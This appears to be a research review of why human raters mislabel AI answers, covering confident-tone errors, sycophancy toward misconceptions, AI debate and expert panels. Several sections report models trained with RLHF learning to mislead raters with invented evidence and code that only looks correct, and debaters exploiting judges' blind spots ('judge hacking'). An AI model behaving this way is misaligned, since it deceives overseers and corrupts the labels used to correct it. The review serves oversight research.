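A rater may prefer a false answer because she couldn't check it, didn't check it when she could have, or checked it but kept her existing belief. These causes need different remedies.

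### Factual errors in assertive answers

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. Five language models wrote 1,500 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, some under hidden instructions to sound authoritative or unsure. Online raters marked each text for seven kinds of error and were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. For reference answers, the researchers checked 300 examples of each kind of error themselves. The table leaves out texts in which the model refused the request.

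| Style | Raters marked a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters missed errors in every style. They judged the authoritative texts the most accurate, although these were the least accurate by the researchers' count. Even if every authoritative text the raters marked as faulty did contain an error, they missed about nine in ten of the faulty ones.

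The researchers knew what they expected to find. Their 300 examples were also divided among five styles (two more varied how complex the language was), with only about 60 in each. The 24.6% therefore comes from roughly 14 texts, and authoritative texts may not contain more errors than ordinary ones. But a sample of this size is large enough to rule out chance as the explanation for a 22-point gap between raters and researchers.

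Raters earned £0.60 for each pair of texts, and the median worker made over £13 an hour, so a typical pair probably took less than three minutes. In that time a rater had to read both texts and make fourteen judgments about errors. Few raters can have looked up many facts, so most of these mistakes probably come from raters not checking facts they could have looked up.

### Length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness

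In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) varied five other surface features. For each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite answers to 100 questions to add the feature, then rewrite the results to remove it, so that GPT-4o had written both versions. Three online raters compared each pair, except for the vagueness pairs. Three of the researchers judged those because they required knowledge of language-processing research. Four reward models also scored the pairs.

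| Feature added | People favoured it | Reward models favoured it | Unanimous human votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 33.7% | 60.1% | 14 of 89 |
| List format | About 90% | 89.5% | 40 of 95 |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | 29 of 91 |
| Agreement with the user | About 50% | Slightly less than people | 19 of 85 |
| Vagueness | Much less than reward models | About 61% | 56 of 98 |

(The last column leaves out pairs with a tie or a three-way split.)

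People disliked padding and jargon when these were the main difference between two answers, while the reward models penalised both far less. Three chatbots that judged the same pairs favoured the agreeable version more often than people or the reward models did, about 75% to 85% of the time. Averaged over the five features, models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs.

Some of that conflict is noise in the human votes. On length, raters were unanimous on only 14 of 89 pairs. Choosing between the two answers at random would produce about 22 unanimous votes on average, or somewhat fewer given that raters could also call a tie. A second human panel would often have contradicted the first, so a reward model that did the same wasn't necessarily wrong.

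The study also can't show whether any of these preferences favours false answers, because it compared the reward models with the majority of human raters, and nobody checked which answers were true. The models matched the majority most closely on lists, which both strongly preferred, but putting a claim about the minimum wage in a numbered list doesn't make it more likely to be true.

The reward models may have learned to favour jargon from ordinary preference data. In a sample of their training pairs where only one answer used jargon, that answer was chosen 54.4% of the time. Answers full of technical terms may often show real expertise, and a model trained on them can learn to reward the terms alone. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the reward models on examples in which the rejected answer had the unwanted feature. This reduced the rate at which the models favoured jargon by about 26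 percentage points and vagueness by about 30.

### Well-written answers that confirm a misconception

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used false answers in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. Sycophancy here means seeking the user's approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with her mistakes. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. One answer corrected the user and explained why, and the other agreed with her. To make the agreeing answer convincing, they told a model to write subtly deceptive paragraphs and used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts.

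Five crowdworkers judged each pair, which gave 1,330 choices. The researchers asked them only which answer was better and told them not to look anything up, to imitate people supervising a model on subjects they don't know well. The crowdworkers tended to choose the truthful answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

Similarly, the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot released in 2023, usually scored the truthful explanation higher than a well-written false answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the false answer higher 45% of the time. When the truthful answer was only something like "I don't think that's right", with no explanation, the model scored the false answer higher 95% of the time.

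"Hard" here means that Claude 2 gave the misconception a relatively high probability of being true. "Climate change is a hoax" and "vaccines are dangerous" are in the easiest group, and the hardest includes a claim about which state grows the most peaches. Grouping the results this way shows how raters do when the truth is obscure to a language model, which is very different from a truth that much of the public rejects. (A few supposed misconceptions are also arguable, such as the claim that processed food has made diets worse.)

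The crowdworkers were judging someone else's misconception, which probably made it easier to reject, whereas users who click a thumbs-up are often rating an answer about their own beliefs. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes experiments in which users rated agreeable answers as better and trusted agreeable models more.

But agreeing with a user is a mistake only if the user is wrong. Sharma and colleagues also analysed 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's preference data and found that, other things being equal, raters somewhat favoured answers that matched the user's views. They also favoured truthful answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets with a grading method that accounts for whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the biggest differences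 often came where agreeing was appropriate. Raters' preference for agreement is therefore less consistent than the misconception experiment alone might suggest.

### Whether RLHF raises approval more than correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two tasks to test whether RLHF makes a model better at getting people to accept false answers.

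In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The reference answer came from three to five people who had read the passage without a time limit. The raters were 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could consult the passage, but had three minutes to decide whether the model was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, so a rater reading at an ordinary speed could read about a fifth of one in that time.

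In the programming task, a model wrote a program and ten students with experience in the language had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it and write their own tests. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests in the dataset, which averaged 34 per problem.

Both tasks compared the same model before and after RLHF, on 250 questions each:

| Task and source of reward | Approval | Rater's verdict wrong | Wrong answer accepted |
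|---|---|---|---|
| Reading; general preference labels | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading; judgments of this kind of task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming; two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

(The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after.)

Correctness barely changed. If it hadn't changed at all, the first two columns would imply that 8.4 of the 9.4 points of extra approval in the first row went to wrong answers, and that nearly all of the extra approval in programming went to programs that didn't work. In the second row, raters would have approved about 11 more wrong answers in every hundred and about 5 fewer right ones. Raters' verdicts in that row were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

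Raters on the reading task earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, so few of them can have been giving answers they didn't believe. They used the full three minutes whether the answers came from the model before or after its training. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, but their tests were too simple. One of the trained model's programs passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests. The earlier version's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests, yet its mistake was easier to find because the code was tidier.

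In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious problems with the training. On the reading task, the reward model was not given the passage, so it could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. The model being trained received a passage cut so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of questions could not be answered from what remained. Under these conditions, it could learn to invent quotations much more easily than it could learn to answer correctly.

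They then repeated the training that used general preference labels, this time with full passages, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original setup had produced no improvement. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were deliberate, because real raters can't read long documents either. But the original paper doesn't mention the limits, and it presents its setup as standard practice.

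The critique removes most of the support for the claim that ordinary RLHF makes a model more misleading about what it has read. The programming result has stronger support, although the training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and nobody has rerun that experiment.

However, Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part of the study, and their objections don't undermine it as a test of raters. The raters saw the passages even though the reward model didn't. They had three minutes and a long document, and when a model defended a wrong answer with consistent arguments and invented evidence, they accepted it about two times in three. This is evidence about the raters regardless of how the model came to write that way.

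### Asking about single facts

Raters can judge one claim at a time instead of a whole answer. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used about 16,000 claims from biographies written by chatbots. Human raters in an earlier project had checked each claim against Wikipedia. Wei and colleagues gave the same claims to a language model that could search Google, and its verdict matched the human label 72% of the time. They then investigated a random sample of 100 disagreements using the wider web. The model was right in 76 cases, the human rater in 19 and neither in 5.

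If those 100 cases are typical, the human label was wrong on 81% of the disagreements. That is about 23% of all the claims, compared with about 7% for the model. Both shares of the total are lower limits, because nobody rechecked the claims on which the human and the model agreed, and both may have been wrong on some of them. The comparison also favours the model, which used the same kind of source as the researchers who settled the disagreements, while the raters had only Wikipedia. Some of the raters' "errors" may be correct reports of what Wikipedia contained, which more careful checking would not have changed.

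Rating single claims has an advantage over rating whole answers, because a rater's general impression of an answer affects how she judges its facts. Hosking and colleagues found this when they showed raters some texts that a model had written for a different request. The raters correctly called these texts irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, although the facts should have been no worse.

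Asking raters about errors can also improve their overall scores. When raters first went through a list of possible errors, their overall scores were more closely related to those errors than the scores of raters who gave only an overall score. A developer could use this effect by asking raters "Is anything here false?" before asking which answer is better, which doesn't require splitting every answer into claims.

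An answer can mislead even if every claim in it is true. Suppose an answer about the minimum wage accurately describes three studies that found no job losses but leaves out every study that found some. A rater who checks each claim will pass them all. Someone must still judge whether the selection of studies is fair, which takes far more knowledge than checking what each study found.

### What time, search tools and narrower questions can fix

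More time helps raters who want to check an answer but can't finish. On the reading task, timed raters misjudged over 40% of answers even before the model was trained with RLHF, measured against reference answers from people who read without a time limit. The time limit probably explains part of the difference, but it can't be the only cause, because the untimed readers had no model arguing for a wrong answer and several of them contributed to each reference answer.

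Search tools also help only raters who use them. Hosking and colleagues encouraged raters to search, but the raters still missed most factual errors. Raters paid per item have a reason to skip the search, because time spent searching lowers their hourly wage. Paying by the hour, requiring a link to a source, or giving a bonus for correct labels on test items would address this incentive more directly than a longer deadline.

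Narrower questions help mostly when raters could check a claim but otherwise wouldn't. A rater asked about one claim knows what to look up, and if she never sees the rest of the answer, its style can't influence her. The Wikipedia comparison suggests that narrower questions help less when the rater lacks access to the right source.

These changes may not help a rater who has checked the evidence and kept a false belief. With more time and a search engine, she may just find more sources that agree with her. These experiments can't show how common this is, because they didn't record what raters believed beforehand. A developer could find out by asking raters what they believe before they start and then logging their searches. If a rater opens a good source that contradicts her and still picks the false answer, more time or a better search tool probably won't change her label.

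Most of the tasks also covered subjects on which raters had few prior beliefs and no political convictions, such as the plot of an unfamiliar story or whether a stranger's program handles large numbers. The mistakes on those tasks therefore come almost entirely from raters who couldn't check the answers or didn't, and the error rates could be too high or too low for a publicly contested question. A rater who already accepts that human activity is warming the climate may reject a polished denial, even if an equally polished false answer would have fooled her on an unfamiliar subject. A rater who rejects human-caused warming may choose the denial even if it is badly written.

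Experts disagree about how the minimum wage affects jobs. On a question like this, time and search tools can help a rater check whether an answer describes a particular study correctly, but not determine which side is right.

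## Experiments on raters who hold opposed beliefs

In two studies, researchers asked raters what they believed before showing them any arguments, and made sure that people on both sides took part. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used claims about COVID-19, on which many people have firm opinions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about.

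Both studies compared two kinds of help. In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and the rater decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The method assumes that a lie is easier to refute than to defend. In consultancy, a single AI system argues for an answer the researchers have assigned to it, which is wrong about half the time. This comparison comes from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023).

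Ordinary preference labelling falls somewhere between consulting a single adviser and watching a debate. A rater who scores one answer is much like someone with a single adviser. A rater who compares two contradictory answers sees both sides but no rebuttals. Neither study tested this kind of comparison, so neither shows how much of any benefit from debate it already provides.

### Mainstream and sceptical raters on COVID-19

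Rahman and colleagues screened 650 people and picked 34 with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The raters judged claims from a set of 121, and specialists had used journal articles to establish the reference answers. In each session, a rater marked a claim true or false and said how confident she was, went through three rounds of argument in which she could ask questions, and then judged the claim again. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, played the debaters and the adviser and had relevant sources to cite. There were 448 sessions with debaters and 448 with an adviser, and sessions lasted about 11 minutes on average.

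Before receiving any help, mainstream raters in the debate sessions were right 64.2% of the time and sceptics 62.0%. Recruiting only mainstream raters instead of only sceptics would therefore have made the labels about two points more accurate. The groups were so small that the true gap could be nearer ten points, but even that is probably much smaller than most people would expect.

One reason is that a general outlook often doesn't settle a particular claim. Rahman and colleagues give the example of the claim that surgical masks stop airborne germs better than home-made cloth ones. Someone who rightly believes that masks work might reject this because it sounds like an attack on masks, and someone who distrusts masks might accept it for the same reason. The researchers also picked claims whose false versions were plausible, which would have removed many easy ones. The two groups would probably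 have disagreed much more on a blunt claim such as "masks do nothing".

The groups' similar average accuracy doesn't show whether they made the same mistakes. A panel containing both could do better than either group alone if mainstream raters were wrong about one set of claims and sceptics about another, but mixing them would achieve little if both were wrong about the same claims.

### What the 15-point gap measures

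| Raters | Debate: before → after | Single adviser: before → after | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

Debate helped the two groups almost equally, by 6.9 points for mainstream raters and 7.0 for sceptics. The abstract reports the greatest improvement for mainstream raters, at 15.2 points, but this figure is the gap between debate and a single adviser after the arguments. It combines a 6.9-point gain under debate, a 7.5-point loss with a single adviser, and a starting point 0.8 points higher in the debate sessions. The same gap for sceptics was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.2), although a figure caption in the paper gives p < 0.01.

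By the paper's counts, raters' accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the single adviser argued for the right answer and fell from 61% to 37% when it argued for the wrong one. These effects nearly cancelled out, so average accuracy barely changed. Mainstream raters ended up on the adviser's side in 78% of sessions and sceptics in 67%, so sceptics may simply have been harder to mislead. When the adviser was wrong, mainstream raters were right only 29% of the time, compared with 47% for sceptics. But these sessions came from only 34 people in each group, and when Rahman and colleagues allowed for repeated judgments by the same person, the difference between the groups could have been due to chance (p = 0.13 for the interaction between belief and procedure).

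An adviser that is wrong half the time is also easy for debate to beat. If raters responded to right and wrong arguments as before, an adviser that was right about 70% of the time would have matched debate, and a more accurate one would have beaten it. *When does debate help a weak judge?* notes that earlier experiments tended to favour debate when the adviser was assigned the wrong answer half the time or when the judge lacked evidence that the debaters could supply. However, a developer who wants labels to correct a model mostly needs raters to notice when the model is wrong. A reliable adviser would raise average accuracy, but raters would still accept most of its mistakes.

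Raters' confidence was also more realistic after debate than after hearing a single adviser. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after a single adviser (lower is better). Someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25, slightly worse than the raters did after debate but better than they did after a single adviser.

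Among raters who began with a wrong answer, debate changed the minds of 61.5% of those with low confidence but only 33.3% of those with high confidence. These groups were small, but the pattern suggests that debate would fix fewer labels on questions that many people get confidently wrong.

The study had no group that only read the sources for 11 minutes. Some or all of the seven-point gain may therefore come from seeing the evidence rather than from hearing two sides argue.

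Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o imitate the raters, giving it their demographic details and beliefs. After debates in which the debaters knew whom they were addressing, the simulated raters were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people. But when both judged the same debates, the simulated raters agreed with the people they were imitating on only about two-thirds of verdicts, and chance alone would produce agreement on half. This low agreement makes simulation a poor way to find out what real sceptics would get wrong.

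### Beliefs about unfamiliar subjects

Carro and colleagues covered ten subjects, including supersonic aircraft, mirror-image molecules and quantum computers. For each subject, a rater first chose between a true and a false general statement, for example about whether anyone has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The rater then chose between a true and a false specific statement, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it only funded research into them and gave up. The researchers wrote each false specific statement to fit the false general one. They took the true statements from sources such as NASA, but no specialists checked them.

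In this design, raters' general beliefs predicted their accuracy well. Before the debate, 61.7% of raters with the true general belief picked the true specific statement, compared with 20.0% of those with the false one. General beliefs predicted accuracy less well for COVID-19 because a rater's outlook helps predict her errors mainly on claims that follow from it. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed has a reason to doubt that anyone banned them, but someone who distrusts masks has little reason to favor either answer about how cloth compares with surgical material.

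Raters' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. Of the 92 raters, 19 switched from the wrong statement to the right one and 4 switched the other way. Those who started with the false general belief improved from 20.0% to 44.4%, which is still worse than guessing.

With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Final accuracy was about nine points higher with debate, but chance could easily produce that gap between groups of 92 and 80 people. The evidence that debate improved accuracy is stronger than the evidence that it works better than a single adviser, partly because the debate group started ten points lower.

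Carro and colleagues also tested whether a correction carries over to related claims. These raters read a debate about one specific statement and then answered a question about another on the same subject, such as a supersonic plane that crashed in 2000. They were right 50.6% of the time on the original question and 58.4% on the new one. Carro and colleagues write that the benefit appears to transfer, because raters did about as well on related claims as on the debated ones. But the 58.4% was not significantly better than guessing, and the confidence interval for the difference between the two debate groups ran from −15 to +13 points, so the data are compatible with both full transfer and no transfer.

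Most of these raters had little attachment to their beliefs. Their average confidence before the debate was 58 out of 100, and questions such as whether exascale computers exist are not politically charged. Carro and colleagues chose such subjects to test debate where prior beliefs are weak. The results therefore support using debate to correct half-informed guesses, which are probably common in preference labels, but the COVID-19 study is the better guide to publicly contested questions.

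### Voting and discussion among raters

The largest improvement in either study came from combining raters' votes. Carro and colleagues took people who had read the same debate, put them into 72 groups of three after the fact, and counted their votes. With each vote weighted by the rater's stated confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

That rise mostly reflects the debate, since plain majority voting improved by the same 19.4 points, from 43.1% to 62.5%. Weighting put two more of the 72 groups on the right side than plain voting did, both before and after the debate. The plain vote's 62.5% is close to the 61% or so that Condorcet's theorem predicts for three independent raters who are each right 57.6% of the time, so it needs no special explanation.

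Even with weighted votes, groups in which most members had started with the false general belief were right only 44.4% of the time after the debate, compared with 86.1% for groups in which most had started with the true belief.

Confidence was more useful for discarding labels than for weighting them. Raters who had read debates were right 61.3% of the time overall and 75.0% of the time when they were at least 85% confident, but only about a quarter of the labels met that threshold. Filtering by confidence depends on confidence tracking accuracy, so it would be risky when raters have heard from a single adviser, which made them more confident but not more accurate.

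Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. In another condition, small groups discussed the question online for 3 to 10 minutes after reading the debate. Seven people switched from right to wrong and six from wrong to right, leaving accuracy at about 62%. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1% after discussion with two AI models, one arguing each side, but this change was not significant either.

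### Outnumbered judges who were right

Carro and colleagues tested panels of AI judges in which every judge was a copy of the same model, Claude Sonnet 4. They instructed some copies to hold the true general belief and others the false one, then had them read a debate and discuss it. They report that judges who held the correct view gave way more often than judges who held the wrong one. The human groups showed no such pattern overall.

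In panels of three, outnumbered judges with the true belief abandoned the right answer 25.8% of the time, while outnumbered judges with the false belief adopted it 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. Outnumbered judges of both kinds switched far more often than judges in the majority, so conformity was the main cause. Requiring a unanimous verdict cut accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

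The paper suggests that wrong positions may be more persuasive, but also that judges given the false belief may have stuck to their instructions more closely. The second explanation seems at least as likely, since a model told to believe something false may keep its answer as part of playing the role. In one analysis that accounted for everyone's confidence, the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.22). The difference also reversed when the panel combined different models with different invented backgrounds. In mixed panels of seven, outnumbered judges abandoned the right answer 11.1% of the time and adopted it 27.8% of the time. Because the models and the backgrounds changed together, the experiment can't show which mattered.

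Other work gives little reason to expect discussion among similar AI judges to help much. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models on right-or-wrong verdicts and found that no group scored higher after discussion than its strongest member did alone.

### How systematic error could defeat a debate

The experiments measured how often raters went wrong when debaters argued for answers that researchers had assigned, but a system trained to win has an incentive to find the questions that people get wrong. Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving address this problem in UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. In the debates they consider, the two sides break a large question into many smaller ones, and people answer only some of them. Asking more people doesn't help where people are reliably wrong, so the procedure has to reach its verdict through other questions.

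Hilton and Irving assume that people are wrong on at most a small share of questions, ε, and that nobody knows which ones. But that share depends on who chooses the questions. If people are wrong on 2% of the questions they normally face, a debater that benefits from their errors could steer the argument until almost every question they answer comes from that 2%.

In their proposed defence, one AI system, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and another, Bob, tries to refute her. Bob may replace people's answers with his own on up to a share ε of questions, so Alice can win only if her case would hold up whichever small set of answers Bob chose to replace. On the minimum wage, a case that rests entirely on raters' judgment that two neighbouring counties are comparable would fail, because Bob could overrule that judgment. A case with several independent lines of evidence might hold up.

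Some true claims would fail too. A reader commenting on the proposal points out that all the answers bearing on a particular question may cover only a tiny fraction of all questions, in which case Bob could overrule every one of them. UK AISI says the aim is to report uncertainty when errors of this size could reverse the verdict. On climate change, that might stop a popular falsehood from winning, but it could also stop the procedure from endorsing what climate scientists have established. The veto is meant for errors whose location is unknown, but on publicly contested questions developers often know where the errors are. Hilton and Irving leave such known errors to other methods.

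Choosing ε is also difficult, because measuring how often people are wrong requires reference answers. One reply to the proposal suggests estimating ε by paying for larger and more expert teams on some questions. It also suggests raising ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lowering it slightly, but this bases the safeguard on whether the system still makes progress rather than on how often people are wrong.

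### Whether mixed juries would help

Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata call the exploitation of people's errors "judge hacking". According to Carro and colleagues, the three argued in 2026 that systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and that a jury of varied people might reduce the risk. The idea is plausible because an argument that exploits one person's blind spot may fail on someone with different beliefs. But Voudouris, Witte and Akata warn that a larger jury won't help if its members share the blind spot.

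Balancing a large jury between two political camps helps only when the camps' average accuracy on the question is above one half, and this can't be determined from the votes. Suppose 80% of people in one camp answer correctly after a debate, but only 30% in the other, and the second camp makes up 70% of the population. A large jury drawn at random would contain about 45% correct votes and would usually return the wrong verdict. A jury with equal numbers from each camp would contain about 55% and would usually be right. But if only 10% of the second camp answered correctly, the balanced jury would contain about 45% correct votes and would usually be wrong too.

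After debates about COVID-19, mainstream and sceptical raters averaged about 70% accuracy, so a balanced jury would probably do reasonably well on similar claims. However, both groups could still have been mostly wrong on some claims. Nobody has compared balanced human juries with one-sided ones on publicly contested questions. Carro and colleagues did study groups of three, but they formed them from existing answers about unfamiliar subjects.

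Debaters would also adapt to a mixed jury. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 2026) found in a preregistered test that biased styles of argument moved people's verdicts towards whichever side used them. Carro and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. The debaters in the COVID-19 and science experiments had no such training, so raters may do worse against debaters trained against them.

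## How far expert panels can supply the reference answer

In the debate experiments, researchers scored a rater as correct if she chose the answer that they or specialists had settled on beforehand. Most tests of labels on contested questions depend on such a reference answer. But specialists also make mistakes, and sometimes they all make the same one, so a panel's verdict needs checking much as raters' labels do.

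### The Spearman–Brown formula

Suppose several economists estimate how many jobs would disappear under each of a long list of proposed minimum wages, and any two economists' estimates correlate at 0.4. That correlation is the reliability of a single expert. In 1910, Charles Spearman and William Brown separately published a formula for the reliability of the average of *k* experts, if *r* is the reliability of one:

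$$R_k = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

With five experts and *r* = 0.4, this gives 2.0/2.6, or 0.77. The average of these five would correlate at 0.77 with the average of another five from the same pool. The correlation would be 0.87 for panels of ten and 0.93 for panels of twenty.

Anything the experts share raises this figure, whether it is knowledge or a mistake. The table splits the variation in one expert's estimates into three sources. Its second column adds a shared bias that is unrelated to the truth and differs from one proposal to the next.

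| | No shared bias | Shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| Variance due to the truth | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Variance due to shared bias | 0 | 0.3 |
| Variance due to each expert's own errors | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Reliability of one expert | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reliability of five experts' average | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Correlation of that average with the truth | 0.88 | 0.70 |

The biased panel looks more reliable but is less accurate. Adding experts would raise its reliability towards 1, but its correlation with the truth would never exceed 0.76.

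Reliability can't reveal a bias that is the same on every item. If every economist overstated job losses by two percentage points on every proposal, the correlations would not change, but every average would be two points too high.

### The Chicago panel of economists

Since 2011, the University of Chicago's business school has asked a panel of prominent American economists whether they agree with statements about policy. *Views among Economists* (Gordon and Dahl, 2013) analysed answers to 80 questions from the panel, which then had 41 members drawn equally from seven leading departments.

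Only 6% of responses took the side opposite to the consensus, and on 32 of the 80 questions nobody did. This count is generous because an economist who answers "uncertain" isn't counted as disagreeing. For example, 54% of the panel rejected a statement that the Federal Reserve's new policies would raise growth by at least one percent and 41% were uncertain, yet the question counts as full agreement. If every answer other than the most common one counts as disagreement, 30% of responses disagreed.

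Economists agreed more on questions with more research behind them. On questions with a large academic literature, the share of "uncertain" responses was 25 percentage points lower than on questions with none, and the share rejecting the consensus was 8 points lower. Gordon and Dahl, who judged the size of each literature themselves, take this as a sign that economists' views follow the evidence. That is plausible, but people who read the same papers also absorb the same errors. If journals favoured studies that found job losses, the whole panel would overestimate the losses, and its members would agree more closely as the literature grew.

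Gordon and Dahl also looked for liberal and conservative camps and found none. Van Gunten, Martin and Teplitskiy (2016), in *Consensus, Polarization, and Alignment in the Economics Profession*, studied the same panel after it had answered nearly 200 questions. They used principal components analysis, which finds the line along which people's answers vary most. That line ran from support for markets to support for government intervention and accounted for 10% to 12% of the variation, more than in any of 1,000 random reshufflings of the data. Economists' positions on one batch of questions correlated at 0.85 with their positions on another. Economists with Republican ties were closer to the market end, as were those at Chicago, Stanford and Yale.

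These findings are compatible, because a search for camps finds none if people are spread along a line with many of them in the middle. Van Gunten and colleagues also argue that "softball" questions, such as one on the drawbacks of the gold standard, inflate the overall level of agreement, which depends on who picks the questions. Answers on the minimum wage were among those that followed the political line most closely, so agreement about the gold standard is little help to a developer who needs a reference answer on wages.

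### The panel on the minimum wage

In 2013, the panel considered whether a federal minimum wage of $9 an hour would make it "noticeably harder" for low-skilled workers to find jobs. The Kent A. Clark Center, which now runs the panel, reports that 34% agreed, 32% disagreed and 24% were uncertain. Weighting the answers by each economist's stated confidence left the split nearly even, at 40% to 38%.

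Some of the panel disagreed about the evidence. Michael Greenstone wrote that it "pretty decisively" showed no effect on employment, while Caroline Hoxby thought that high unemployment among low-skilled workers showed their wages were already too high. Others may have disagreed only about what counts as "noticeably" harder to find work. David Cutler expected it to become a bit harder but wasn't sure how noticeably, and Richard Schmalensee was sure of some effect but thought "noticeably" went too far. Two economists who both expect a 1% fall in jobs could give opposite answers to this question.

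The wording of later questions probably mattered too. The Cato Institute reports that 26% of the panel agreed in 2015 that a $15 minimum wage would make the employment rate of low-wage workers "substantially lower", and that about half agreed some years later that $15 would lower their employment "in many states". Economists may have changed their minds in between, but "lower" is also much easier to accept than "substantially lower".

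The panel's views on the policy also didn't match its views on the facts. In 2013, 47% of the panel thought the $9 minimum wage would be desirable and 11% thought it wouldn't. Only 32% had denied that it would make jobs noticeably harder to find, so at least 15% of the panel supported the policy without denying that effect. A developer who took the policy vote as a guide to the employment effect would get the wrong impression.

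### Changing the name on a statement

Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who Said or What Said?*, tested whether economists judge a claim by who made it. They sent 15 statements to 2,425 economists in 19 countries. Most of the statements came from well-known mainstream economists, but the name beside each one varied at random. One economist might see a statement attributed to Friedrich Hayek, while another saw the same statement attributed to Sigmund Freud. One group saw no names.

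Statements attributed to a mainstream name received an average agreement rating of 3.6 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Using a less mainstream name lowered agreement by 0.26 points, or 7.3%, and giving no name lowered it by 0.41 points, or 11.3%. Yet 82% of the participants said that people should reject an argument only on its substance.

So even the less mainstream names seem to have added about 0.15 points compared with no name. That comparison is harder to interpret than the one between names, because the economists who saw no names also read a note saying that the researchers had left them out to get economists to judge the content, and this may have made them more critical.

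The less mainstream names mostly belonged to people further left. They lowered agreement by only 0.05 standard deviations among economists on the far left, but by 0.36 among those on the far right. Javdani and Chang argue that this difference must reflect ideological bias, because a reasonable adjustment for a source's credibility would be the same whatever the reader's politics. But a reasonable adjustment can depend on what the reader already believes. An economist who has concluded that markets usually work well has some reason to distrust a Marxist's judgment about them, which an economist who has concluded the opposite lacks. The experiment shows that names influence economists in line with their politics, but it can't show how much of that influence is unreasonable.

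Javdani and Chang's study used statements about fairness and method as well as facts, and deliberately chose complex ones. The effect of attribution might be smaller for a plain claim about employment. In any case, a developer can easily remove this influence by hiding who wrote an answer, including which company's model wrote it.

Hiding the names attached to statements would not stop panel members' politics from affecting their answers. Even when all the names were mainstream, economists on the far right agreed with the statements less than economists on the far left did, by 0.61 standard deviations. Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu predicted economists' politics from phrases in their academic papers, and the predictions correlated with the economists' answers to the Chicago panel's more partisan questions. The answer to such questions therefore depends partly on who is on the panel.

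### How V-Dem combines experts' ratings

Democracy ratings raise a different problem, because each expert may be consistent while all of them slowly change their standards. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) collects ratings from thousands of experts, usually five to ten for each country and question. One question is whether a national election was free and fair, on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("yes"). Experts who answer the same question typically differ from the group's average by 20% to 25% of the scale.

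Some of that spread comes from strictness. One expert may call an election with scattered violence a 3 while another calls it a 2, though they know the same facts and take the same view of them. V-Dem therefore doesn't simply average the scores. In its statistical model, each country has a true level *z* in each year, which experts perceive with some error, and each expert has her own boundaries between one score and the next. If τ is her boundary between a 2 and a 3, and σ is the typical size of her error, the probability that she gives at least a 3 is

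$$P(\text{score} \ge 3) = \Phi\left(\frac{z-\tau}{\sigma}\right)$$

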